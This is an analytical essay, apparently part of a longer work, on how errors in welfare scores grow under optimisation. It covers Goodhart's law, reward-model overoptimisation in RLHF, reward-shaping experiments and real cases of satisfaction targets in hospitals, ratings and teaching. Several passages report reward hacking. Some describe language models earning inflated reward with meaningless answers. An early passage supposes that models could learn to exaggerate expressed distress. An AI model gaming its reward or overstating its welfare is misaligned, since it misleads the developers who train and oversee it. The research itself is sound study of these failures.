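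AI systems that report their own welfare could also have a reason to exaggerate. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how five models treated other AI systems, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed more consideration for those that expressed more distress. If expressing distress brings help, training that rewards models for completing tasks could teach them to express more of it, just as Ana learned to claim a stronger preference for the library. The result doesn't show that any model fakes distress.

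In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues that AI systems feel nothing and that developers must not train them to act as if they do. He objects to the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's values, which says the company is unsure whether Claude's interests matter morally. He thinks this teaches Claude that it may be conscious and may deserve rights. He is right that a model's claims to have feelings could come from training, but so could its denials, so neither is much evidence of whether it has feelings.

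Hibbard's solution is difficult to apply to language models. The town can ask Ana what she wants before an AI alters her, but a language model has no settled values before training for a developer to consult. Limiting the scale doesn't help either, since a developer can train a model to answer 10 and then run a million copies. Developers could at least avoid rewarding models for their answers to welfare questions, and compare those answers with the models' behaviour and internal activity. Even then, training a model to be cheerful with customers might also make it more cheerful when someone asks how it is.

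## How errors in a welfare score grow under optimisation

Exaggeration, flattery and uneven scales all make a plan's score differ from the true welfare it would produce. For any plan x, we can write

$$S(x) = W(x) + \varepsilon(x)$$

where S is the score, W is true welfare and ε is the error. Even if the errors average zero across all possible plans, they can do a lot of damage, because the optimiser doesn't pick a plan at random. It picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly either by being good or by having a large positive error.

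Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example (quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all truly worth 0, and the estimates of their value are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will expect 0.85 on average and get 0. This overestimate grows as the optimiser considers more plans. By a formula in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), it would average 1.54 with ten equally good options and 3.24 with a thousand.

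Choosing the plan with the highest score can still be worthwhile when some plans are better than others. Suppose the town scores 100 plans, and both true welfare and error follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score is 3.55 above the mean, and half of this is error, so the chosen plan is 1.77 better than the mean. The best plan would have been 2.51 better than the mean.

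Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors that have nothing to do with welfare. If a plan's score is s points above average, we should expect its true welfare to be above average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}\,s$$

They show that nearly the same rule holds for errors that stay within narrow limits. In both cases, true welfare lags behind the score but keeps rising with it.

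*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this seems to be the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because we can use Bayes' theorem to shrink each score towards the average. Shrinking the scores changes the town's decision only if some scores are more reliable than others. If five residents give the pool an average of 8 and 5,000 give the library an average of 7, the library may be the better choice. If all the scores are equally reliable, the town picks the same plan as before but expects less from it. The town also has to know how large the errors typically are, which is hard to find out without another measure of true welfare.

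### Four ways a score can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call this first problem regressional Goodhart. It affects every inexact measure, and they distinguish it from three others.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser reaches conditions where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. A town where people answer 7.5 on average is probably better to live in than one where they answer 7. But if every resident answered 10, the most likely explanation would be that they were afraid to give any other answer. The optimiser's model may also be too simple. Suppose most people spend up to ten hours a week with friends, and within this range those who spend more time are more satisfied. An optimiser that assumed this trend continued might schedule 100 hours a week.

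In causal Goodhart, the optimiser's own action breaks the link between score and goal. Ana's welfare affects her mood, and her mood affects her report. If the town hands out cake on the morning of the survey, it raises her mood and her report but hardly changes her life, so her answer becomes a less reliable guide to how she is doing the rest of the year. The most direct version is metric manipulation, where the optimiser changes the recorded number itself. Neither requires the optimiser to make a mistake, and one that understood moods perfectly would be better at raising reports without improving lives.

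Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else whose goals differ from the optimiser's. Ana's claim to prefer the library by 4 is one example. People can also exploit errors without misreporting anything. A builder who knows that residents overrate pools with beautiful brochures might submit only designs that photograph well. Everyone answers honestly, but the town picks the design with the highest score, and that depends largely on the photographs.

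The right remedy depends on which of these errors the town faces. Surveying more people reduces random error but not error caused by fear. A strategyproof rule removes Ana's reason to exaggerate but doesn't address the effect of the cake.

### How often extreme errors occur

A distribution has a light tail if extreme values are extremely rare, as with people's heights, and a heavy tail if they are much more common, as with wealth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a score depends on the tail of the distribution of its error. In effect, they rank all possible plans by score, keep only the top fraction, and examine how true welfare changes as that fraction shrinks. For most of their results, they assume that the error is independent of welfare.

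If welfare and error are both normally distributed, optimisation keeps helping, although the correlation between score and welfare among the top plans falls extremely slowly towards zero. If welfare has a maximum and the error has an exponential tail, which is somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's, welfare rises for a while and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless. In the strong form, further optimisation does harm. This happens, for example, when welfare has a maximum and the errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number.

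To see why welfare falls, take two plans that both score at least 1,000. One has a true welfare of 10 and the other has 0, so their errors must be at least 990 and 1,000. Under a power law, the higher this minimum is, the further above it we should expect the error to be, so the worse plan will tend to have the higher score.

We can see both the rise and the fall in a small example. Suppose the true welfare of possible plans ranges evenly from 0 to 10, and the scores are exact except for one plan in a thousand, which has a faulty score. In one version the fault adds a random amount between 0 and a million points, and in the other it adds exactly 1 point. The table gives the average true welfare of the plan with the highest score:

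| Plans the town considers | Faults of up to a million points | Faults of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 9.7 |

When the faults are huge, the town does better considering 100 plans than ten, but considering 10,000 is no better than picking one at random. A list that long almost certainly includes some faulty scores, and the town picks whichever plan has the largest fault. If the faults are 1 point, considering too many plans does very little harm.

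Under the strong form, the town in this case loses what it gained from optimising but does no worse than chance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same when welfare has a maximum and the errors follow a power law. If welfare has a heavy tail too, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When huge benefits are more common than huge errors, a huge score is more likely to reflect a huge benefit than a huge error, so the town should believe Dan when he reports 40.

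A high correlation between score and welfare is surprisingly little protection. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the correlation is ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of the plans than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2}-1}$$

With a correlation of 0.9, this is about 49%, so the town should rule out only the worse-scoring half. To pick safely from the top 1%, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. This is only a rough guide, and the harm started much later in the example where welfare also followed a power law.

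### When the error depends on welfare

The independence assumption fits welfare reports poorly. An optimiser that manipulates people gains the most from those with the lowest scores, so the largest errors may occur where welfare is lowest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of welfare, but have heavier tails where welfare is lower. Maximising the score then drives expected welfare down without limit.

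Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They first assume that welfare and error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among plans that score above some very high threshold m, average welfare is then roughly

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

Suppose a is 4 and b is 1. If welfare and error are unrelated, about 80% of a very high score is real welfare. If c is 1, so that better plans tend to be overrated, the figure falls to 71%. If c is −1, better plans tend to be underrated and need even more welfare to reach a high score, so the figure rises to 100%.

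Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. The correlation between score and welfare among the top plans goes to zero, but welfare keeps rising. They assume that welfare varies more than the error, and their formula suggests why the assumption matters. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so higher scores go with lower welfare even without heavy tails. An optimiser that mainly manipulated miserable people could produce this pattern.

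They also give an example with heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors occur mostly when welfare is close to its minimum of zero. As the optimiser raises the score, welfare falls towards zero. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because an extreme error is then stronger evidence that welfare is very low. If the probability density of an error falls with the cube of its size, doubling an already very high threshold for the score divides welfare by about 4. If it falls with the fifth power, welfare is divided by about 16. The example is artificial, but it shows that lighter tails aren't always safer when error and welfare are linked.

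A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such a link might arise when a system changes people. A recommender adjusts its suggestions according to whether a user wants more or less of something, while the user's taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The score and the goal both measure how closely the suggestions match the user's current taste over 100 rounds, but the score is calculated with too slow a drift in taste. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version achieved 56,539 on the goal, while the version with the highest score achieved 986, less than 2% as much. A developer who saw a correlation of 0.8 in testing might well have thought the score was good enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders, and the numbers depend on choices they made.

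### Why a penalty for drifting can fail

Developers of language models have met the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this goes too far. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its judgments. They then optimised for a small model's score and checked the results against the large one, which served as the true goal. The true score rose at first and later fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score followed the formula

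$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance all of the gain has gone. More data and larger reward models gave better results.

A common safeguard is to penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new model often gives answers that the original would almost never have given. The penalty is meant to keep the model to answers that the reward model scores reliably.

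In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and that these very high rewards are all errors. Answers with a reward above 1,000 are then one in a billion. If the new model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise answers as the original does, its average reward rises by about 15, at a divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times, the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. Almost all its answers are the same as before, so people are no better off.

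If the original model's rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, getting 1% of answers to a reward of 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000, which the penalty would easily prevent. Kwa and colleagues prove that true welfare can grow without limit under a weak enough penalty if welfare has no maximum and the errors are light-tailed and independent of welfare.

It also matters here whether the errors are independent of true welfare. In one of their examples, scores have large, normally distributed errors when true welfare is between −1 and 1 and are exact otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outcomes, so aiming for a higher score never gets welfare much above 1.

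Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models on random text and on another language model's answers. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Gao and colleagues still saw the true score fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error and quality are linked, so features that earn undeserved reward may also make an answer worse.

Other penalties may work better. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of how much more likely the new model makes something. In the example above, the penalty would be about 100,000 for the first way of cheating and 100 million for the second, so rare but extreme cheating would no longer be worthwhile. The paper proves that optimising with such a penalty can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, and reports better results in every environment it tests.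 But the right strength for the penalty depends on how well the score correlates with the true reward under the original behaviour, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, and for welfare the town would have to guess that correlation.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more broadly in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that because nobody can write down the true goal mathematically, nobody can know the tail of the error or predict when optimisation will start to do harm. They therefore want a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. Their claim about what we can't know seems right, and it applies to welfare too. They also treat the strong form as a plausible default, because a score can leave out so many things people care about. I find this less convincing, since an error can grow in many directions without having a heavy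 tail, but it is a good reason for caution.

### What a cap does not give

Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the reward for each answer prevents the failure they describe. If developers limit only the average reward, a model can reach the limit with a few answers that are scored far too high, and it then earns no more reward for improving its ordinary answers.

Bounded errors do come with a simple guarantee. Suppose no score is ever wrong by more than e in either direction. Let x be the plan with the highest score and y the plan with the highest true welfare. Then

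$$W(x) \ge S(x) - e \ge S(y) - e \ge W(y) - 2e$$

so the town loses at most 2e by trusting the score. If e is 0.5, the chosen plan is at most 1 point worse than the best one. If errors can only inflate scores, the loss is at most e, and this is why the town never lost more than 1 point in the right-hand column of the table.

However, a 0 to 10 scale limits the score, not the error. If true welfare also runs from 0 to 10, a miserable person who answers 10 has an error of 10. The guarantee then limits the town's loss to 20 points, which is useless because the town could never lose more than 10. For someone like Dan, whose true gain is 40, even an honest answer of 10 is off by 30.

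We can check this by capping the scores in the table at 10. A plan with a huge fault then scores 10 instead of half a million. Plans without faults all score slightly less than 10, so the faulty plan still wins. If several faulty plans tie, the town picks one at random. The results in the middle column don't change.

A bounded scale protects a survey average well against a few people's exaggerated or false answers, but poorly against anything that affects everyone's answers at once. On a 0 to 10 scale, one person's faulty answer can hardly move the average of a large survey, but if the optimiser drugs every resident, the average goes to 10.

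Once reports reach the top of the scale, the score can't distinguish a good life from a manipulated answer. If better healthcare and a drug both produce a 10, they are equally good by that measure, and an optimiser that also minimises spending will choose the drug if it is cheaper.

The 2e guarantee also assumes that the optimiser finds the highest score, but training usually improves a system in small steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that an error can do harm even if it doesn't give a bad answer the highest score. If a bad answer gets a mediocre reward that is still above the model's current average, training can stall around that answer.

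Capping the reward can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI that trades shares, where a few enormous gains and losses matter most. If its developers cap its reward, the AI has no incentive to take those gains and losses into account.

### Bounding rewards in a small language model

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, which they have since revised, compare several ways of limiting rewards. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, to raise the scores of a reward model that picked the better of two answers about 70% of the time. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared its answers with those it gave before this stage of training. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. These win rates are length-controlled, meaning that they adjust for the effect of longer answers on the judge:

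| Reward during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of a running average | 0% |
| Measured in standard deviations from a running average | 0.03% |
| Scaled from 0 to 1 between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Bounded and compared with a reference answer | 70.8% |

When rewards were unlimited, the reward model's scores kept rising while the answers became useless. One model, asked to help with slides about computer chips in aerospace, produced impressive-sounding words with almost no meaning.

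Fu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, compares each answer with one that the original model gave to the same request. If the reward model gives the two answers r and r₀, the training reward is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_0)}}$$

This is 0.5 if the two answers score the same, 0.88 if the new answer is 2 points ahead, and 0.98 if it is 4 points ahead. The model therefore gains a lot by scoring somewhat higher than the original answer, but almost nothing by raising an already high score. The reward model is also least reliable at high scores. The formula can be read as the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the new answer, and Fu and colleagues found that it tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8.

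Both the limit and the reference answer seem to matter. Applying the same formula to r alone, without subtracting r₀, gave substantially worse results.

It is less clear why clipping failed, since it also limits the reward. The reason may be that the limits move with the running average. Suppose the average starts at 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so no answer can earn more than 1. If the model learns to get inflated scores of around 20, the average follows and the limit rises to about 21, so there is no ceiling over the whole of training. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that a fixed ceiling did reduce the problem, which fits this explanation.

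But the minimum and maximum in the fourth row also move, and that method reached 67.0%, so a moving reference can't be the full explanation. The difference may be that this method makes inflation less rewarding as it continues. If scores have ranged from 0 to 5, one more point adds 0.2 to the reward, but if they have ranged from 0 to 50, it adds only 0.02. With clipping, a point inside the limits always adds a full point. I infer this from how the methods work. Fu and colleagues don't test it, but they could by repeating the clipping experiment with the average and standard deviation fixed at their starting values.

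Fu and colleagues also trained models with the three most successful methods for twice as long. The win rate fell with min-max scaling but stayed fairly stable with their own method. They say their method mainly helps by giving developers more time to stop training before the answers get worse, and does little to improve the best result a model reaches.

The benefit of limiting rewards also varied between models and training methods. Qwen3-4B-Base, another small model, did not collapse with unlimited rewards. Under one training method it did slightly better without the limit, winning about 84% of comparisons, compared with 81% with the limit. Most of the results rely on AI judges, but two of the researchers also rated 200 comparisons from one experiment. They preferred the trained model's answers 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the AI judge's 68.5%.

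### How far rewards resemble welfare reports

A reward model's scores have some of the same problems as people's reports. They have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues set the original model's average score to 0 before comparing reward models, much as the town might normalise its residents' answers. Scores and reports can also stop measuring what we care about when somebody optimises for them.

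But part of the benefit that Fu and colleagues found may have little to do with Goodhart's law. Many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make this prediction harder. Bounded rewards helped less with a training method that has no critic. A town that surveys its residents has no critic to stabilise, so we shouldn't expect it to see improvements as large as a rise from 0.1% to 70.8%.

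Unlike a reward model, which stays the same while developers train against it, Ana has a stake in the result and may change her report once she learns how the town uses it. Fu and colleagues could use a separate judge to check whether the answers had really improved, but nobody can observe Ana's true welfare to check her report.

The reference points differ in a similar way. The reference answers in Fu and colleagues' method come from a copy of the original model that training can't alter. Ana's reference point is the best life she can imagine, so an optimiser can raise her answer to 10 by lowering her expectations, without improving her life.

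## What happens when institutions target satisfaction scores

The town that adds up reports is a simple version of a real proposal by economists. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, argue that a government needs one overarching goal because several goals may conflict. They think this goal should be the total wellbeing of everyone, now and in the future, with a small discount for uncertainty. They measure it in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year.

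In *A Happy Choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019) describe how a government with a fixed budget would rank policies by how much happiness they produce per pound and fund them from the top until the money runs out. The happiness per pound of the last policy funded then becomes the minimum that departments can use to judge new proposals one at a time. In the paper's UK estimates, doubling a household's income raises a person's life satisfaction by 0.14 points, while going from depression to full mental health raises it by 0.71. Curing one person's depression therefore raises life satisfaction about as much as doubling the incomes of five people, which is one reason Frijters, Clark and colleagues want to spend more on mental health.

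Frijters and his co-authors don't claim that the wellbeing measure is perfect, but they think that a public list of estimates, however rough, is better than officials' gut feelings. They expect the measure to improve as "quality-adjusted life years" did. Health services have used those to compare treatments for decades, starting with crude surveys and improving them as critics found faults. Layard adds that even policymakers who don't care about wellbeing for its own sake should promote it, because it improves productivity, learning and life expectancy.

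Frijters and Krekel (2021), in *A Handbook for Wellbeing Policy-Making*, ask what would happen if a country replaced GDP with subjective wellbeing as its main measure of progress. No country has gone that far, but Britain and New Zealand use satisfaction as one consideration among many. Britain's statistics office has included four wellbeing questions in its surveys since 2011, and the Treasury's guide to appraising policies has accepted wellbeing as a valid aim since 2018. Treasury guidance from 2021 values a WELLBY, a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for a year, at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. A programme that raised 1,000 people's satisfaction by half a point for a year would therefore be worth about £6.5 million. Dalziel, Saunders and Saunders (2023), in *Subjective and Objective Measures in a National Wellbeing Framework*, report that New Zealand's Treasury and statistics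 office maintain three wellbeing frameworks between them.

### Why an index might stop being trustworthy

The economist Bruno Frey accepts that satisfaction surveys work well when nothing depends on them, but thinks that making the scores a goal would ruin the surveys. Frey and Gallus (2013) give two reasons in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*.

One risk of targeting satisfaction scores is that citizens would answer strategically. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government could claim to be less happy than she is to make the government look bad, and a right-wing voter could do the opposite. Nobody can say in advance which group would affect the scores more. Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, add that if unhappy regions received more money, their residents would have a reason to underreport their happiness. They also imagine courts that pay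 accident victims less if they adapt quickly to their injuries. Every victim would then claim to be adapting slowly.

These incentives differ a lot in strength. The accident victim's answer determines her own payment. The voter's answer hardly moves the average of a large survey on a bounded scale, so she has little to gain by lying, but she also loses nothing by it and may enjoy sending a message. The regional case is in between, but a local newspaper or mayor could strengthen the incentive by reminding everyone what the region gains from a low score.

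The other reason is that governments would manipulate the index. In *Political economy of happiness* (2013), Frey and Gallus list ways to do it. A government could run the survey in spring or on Valentine's Day. It could move the questions about politics to the end, since people tend to report lower wellbeing just after answering them. It could leave out prisoners and include tourists, or follow up with non-respondents only in prosperous neighbourhoods. It could discard very low answers by claiming that nobody could have meant them, or announce that a different index was more scientific. More drastically, it could invent answers or hand out a pill that made people feel happier.

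Almost all of this is prediction. No government has tied its budget to a single satisfaction score, and Frey and his co-authors draw their evidence from other statistics. When unemployment became politically important in Britain in the 1980s, the government repeatedly changed how it counted the unemployed, and all but one of the changes lowered the figure. Argentina reported inflation of 9.7% when it was probably close to 24%. The European Commission found that Greece had deliberately misreported its public finances. Frey and Gallus say there is little research on how much governments manipulate even economic statistics.

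These cases are good evidence that some governments will distort a number that voters judge them by. It is less clear whether satisfaction scores would be more vulnerable. Frey and Gallus think so, because a false inflation figure conflicts with prices that people can see in the shops, while nobody can look up how satisfied a person is. But satisfaction surveys are cheap, and Frey and Stutzer point out that other people can repeat one that looks rigged. The claim that an index "can no longer be trusted" once it becomes a goal therefore seems too strong to me. The worry is reasonable, but its seriousness would depend on who ran the survey and what consequences the answers had.

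### Honest answers to an incomplete question

A satisfaction target could also go wrong even if every citizen and official were honest. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2019) reply to Frijters and his co-authors in *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* that a single question may give some things less weight than people themselves do. One of them later posted a passage left out of the published reply, *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, on what would follow from this. A government that maximises life satisfaction on a limited budget will look for whatever raises it most cheaply. If people's answers give too little weight to the future, for example, the government may spend too little on education.

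Suppose that only two things matter in the town, company (C) and financial security (M), and that they matter equally. When people rate their satisfaction, however, they give security only half the weight it deserves:

$$W = C + M \qquad S = C + 0.5M$$

Before the town adopts the target, its prosperous districts have more of both C and M. If C equals M within each district, true welfare W is 2C and the score S is 1.5C, so their correlation is 1 and a researcher would find nothing wrong with the survey.

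Now the town has £10 million to spend. Each million produces 2 points of company if it goes to social clubs, or 3 points of security if it goes to income support:

| Spending | Gain in the score | Gain in true welfare |
|---|---|---|
| £5 million on each | 17.5 | 25 |
| £10 million on clubs | 20 | 20 |
| £10 million on income support | 15 | 30 |

The town spends all the money on clubs and produces a third less welfare than it could have. If it had previously split the money equally, the new target raises the score by 2.5 points and lowers true welfare by 5.

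The damage depends on how wrong the weights are. If the score gives security a fraction k of its proper weight, the town wrongly chooses clubs over income support only when clubs do more than k times as much good. It therefore loses less than 1 − k of the possible gain. With k at 0.9, a wrong choice would lose less than a tenth of that gain, which an advocate of wellbeing targets could reasonably accept.

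There is some evidence that the real weights are further off. Benjamin and his co-authors describe a survey of 561 students from 23 American medical schools, who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students also predicted how happy and satisfied they would be at each of their top choices, and rated features such as prestige. The researchers used the rankings to work out how much of one feature students would give up for another, then repeated the calculation with predicted happiness or satisfaction. The two sets of ratios typically differed by 60% or more. In an earlier study with hypothetical choices, people were more likely to choose a higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied.

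This may mean that satisfaction questions undervalue income, or that people overvalue it when they choose. Frey and Stutzer cite research showing that people overestimate how satisfied material goods will make them. Benjamin and his co-authors try to allow for such mistakes by defining wellbeing as what people would choose if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Medical students do think hard about where to train, but nobody can observe a perfectly informed choice, so the dispute is partly about which kind of mistake is more common.

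*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) asked online workers in the US to choose between small improvements in 126 aspects of their lives, each rated from 0 to 100. For the 896 people in the main sample, a point of life satisfaction was worth about twice as much as a point of an average aspect. Many aspects of family life, financial security and health were worth 5 to 20 times the average, and for parents a point of their children's health was worth 67 times the average. If life satisfaction included everything people cared about, we would expect it to rank much nearer the top. Some people may have chosen their children's health because it was the respectable answer, but the researchers found that social desirability explained only 15% of the variation between aspects.

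They propose instead an index that covers many aspects of life and weights each one by how people trade it off against the others. With the right weights, the town in the example would choose income support. But the index needs much longer surveys, and its weights are accurate only for small changes. People could also misreport their priorities as well as their satisfaction. Ana could overstate how much she cares about libraries in general, instead of how satisfied a new one would make her.

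### Patients and pain treatment

Smaller institutions have attached consequences to satisfaction scores for years, and their experience is the closest we have to a test.

In October 2012 Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people, began withholding a small part of hospitals' payments and returning it based on their performance, including their scores on a patient survey. Two of the survey questions were about pain. Hospitals got credit only for patients who chose the best possible answer, for example that staff "always" did everything they could to help.

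Many doctors complained that the pain questions in Medicare's payment formula put pressure on them to prescribe opioids. In 2016 Medicare's administrators decided to remove the questions from the formula to eliminate any financial pressure doctors might feel, but said they knew of no scientific study linking the scores to prescribing. In a 2017 *JAMA* paper, Jay Lee and colleagues compared opioid prescriptions after surgery with pain scores at hospitals in Michigan and found no correlation. So prescribing more opioids probably wouldn't have raised a hospital's score, though some doctors may have believed it would.

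The payments may not have changed much else either. Papanicolas and colleagues (2017) found that patients' experience of hospitals improved modestly, but found no evidence that Medicare's incentives led to meaningful gains (*Patient Hospital Experience Improved Modestly, But No Evidence Medicare Incentives Promoted Meaningful Gains*). Scores still had room to rise, since about seven in ten patients rate their hospital 9 or 10 out of 10. One explanation is that the money at stake was small and most patients had no reason to care about their hospital's bonus.

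Studies have found both better and worse outcomes among more satisfied patients. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) followed about 52,000 American adults and found that the most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on healthcare than the least satisfied quarter and were 26% more likely to die during the study, after adjusting for their health and other differences. The link with deaths may not be causal, because seriously ill people may see their doctors more often and like them better as a result. Glickman and colleagues (2010) studied heart attack patients at 25 American hospitals and found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had lower death rates. Both results could be right, since Glickman's study covered hospital care and Fenton's mostly covered people's ordinary doctors.

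### Five stars for almost everyone

Online ratings are a much clearer case of scores bunching near the top of the scale. *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb, Where Every Stay Is Above Average* (Zervas, Proserpio and Byers, 2015) found that about 95% of Airbnb properties had an average rating of 4.5 or 5 stars, and hardly any averaged below 3.5. Hotels on TripAdvisor averaged 3.8.

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied ratings on a website where employers hire freelancers. The share of jobs that earned five stars rose from about a third in 2007 to more than four-fifths in 2016. Part of the rise could reflect better work, but ratings rose faster than the tone of employers' written comments improved. The researchers think employers inflated their ratings to avoid harming workers. Once most workers have five stars, giving four does real damage, so even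 a mildly disappointed employer gives five.

Unlike Ana, these employers gain almost nothing from exaggerating. They do it out of kindness or to avoid an argument. If a popular nurse's job depended on a satisfaction survey, patients could exaggerate for similarly unselfish reasons.

The website also asked employers for a private rating that workers couldn't see, and these ratings stayed more critical than the public ones. After the website began showing future employers a combined score based on the private ratings, those started to rise too. This is unusually good evidence that the consequences of a rating affect the answers, because the change came partway through and the people giving the ratings were much the same.

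Inflated ratings can still contain some information. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that the typical eBay seller has 100% positive feedback. But many unhappy buyers leave no review, so Nosko and Tadelis counted missing reviews against the seller. The new score was much better at separating good sellers from bad ones. It worked partly because sellers didn't know about it. If eBay had published it, sellers would have had a reason to pester every buyer for a review.

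### Students, teachers and grades

Universities often consider students' ratings when they decide whom to promote, which gives teachers a reason to please students with easy courses or high grades. In 2004 Wellesley College in Massachusetts capped average grades at B+ in most of its lower-level courses. The cap forced departments that had graded generously to change, but made little difference to those that already graded strictly. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared the two groups before and after the cap, and found that students' ratings of their professors and enrolment both fell in the departments that had to lower their grades.

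This shows that grades affect ratings, but not that professors had been giving high grades to get good ratings, though they would have had a reason to. Rojstaczer and Healy (2012) found in *Where A Is Ordinary* that 43% of grades at American colleges were As, up 28 percentage points since 1960. Ratings can't be the only cause of this rise, since grades rose quickly in the 1960s, before most universities used ratings to judge their staff.

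Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied whether highly rated professors teach better, using data on more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The Academy assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and requires them to take follow-up courses. Professors whose students did well in the current course got better ratings, but their students tended to do worse in the follow-up courses. Students may have given higher ratings to professors who taught for the exam than to those who taught them to understand the subject.

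Older evidence is more favorable to ratings. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined studies of courses with several teachers and a common exam, and found a correlation of 0.43 between teachers' ratings and their students' results. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) re-examined this kind of study in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* and found that small studies had produced most of the correlation and that larger ones showed almost none.

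Students sometimes have a stake in the score as well. Britain surveys final-year students about their courses, and newspapers use the answers in university rankings. In 2008 somebody recorded staff in the psychology department at Kingston University telling students to give high answers and warning that employers would think less of their degrees if the university did badly. The funding council removed the department from that year's results. This is the nearest real case to Frey's prediction about citizens, although staff had to point out to the students that they all had the same interest in exaggerating.

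### Safeguards

Frey and Gallus suggest that an organisation as independent as a central bank should run the survey. This should prevent the crudest manipulation, such as inventing answers, holding surveys on Valentine's Day and sending reminders selectively. But an honest statistician would still record the effects of a tax rebate paid the week before the survey, or of a government-controlled press that told people they were fortunate. Citizens could also still answer strategically. Frey and Stutzer say that the effectiveness of such rules "remains to be tested".

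Governments could also publish several indicators. Frey and Gallus think politicians would struggle to manipulate many at once, and that observers could spot a false one when it stopped moving with the others. If reported satisfaction rose sharply while unemployment, illness and suicide stayed the same, we should suspect the survey. Layard and De Neve's objection to having several goals still applies, because a government choosing between a clinic and a school needs some way of weighing them. But it could maximise one measure and use the others as checks. This would also help with misweighting if the checks included whatever the satisfaction question undervalued.

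Another option is to hide which answers count. The freelancing website's private ratings suggest this can work, but only until people find out. Rotating the questions is more practical, because people can't prepare answers to questions they haven't seen. But a new question breaks the comparison with earlier years, and ministers who controlled the timing could drop questions that made them look bad. The statistics office would have to fix the rotation in advance, perhaps by lottery, and repeat some of the same questions every year.

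Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, doubts that any technical fix will be enough. He knows of no way to measure wellbeing that gives people a reason to answer truthfully, so he thinks governments should protect the motivation people already have to do so. He would use satisfaction data to identify problems and inform public debate, but never tie it directly to decisions. He also objects to treating citizens as "metric stations" that supply readings but have no say. He cites an experiment in which 49 Indonesian villages chose local development projects, some through representatives and others by direct vote. The projects were much the same either way, but people who had voted directly were considerably more satisfied with them. An optimiser that identified the right project from a survey would not provide this benefit.

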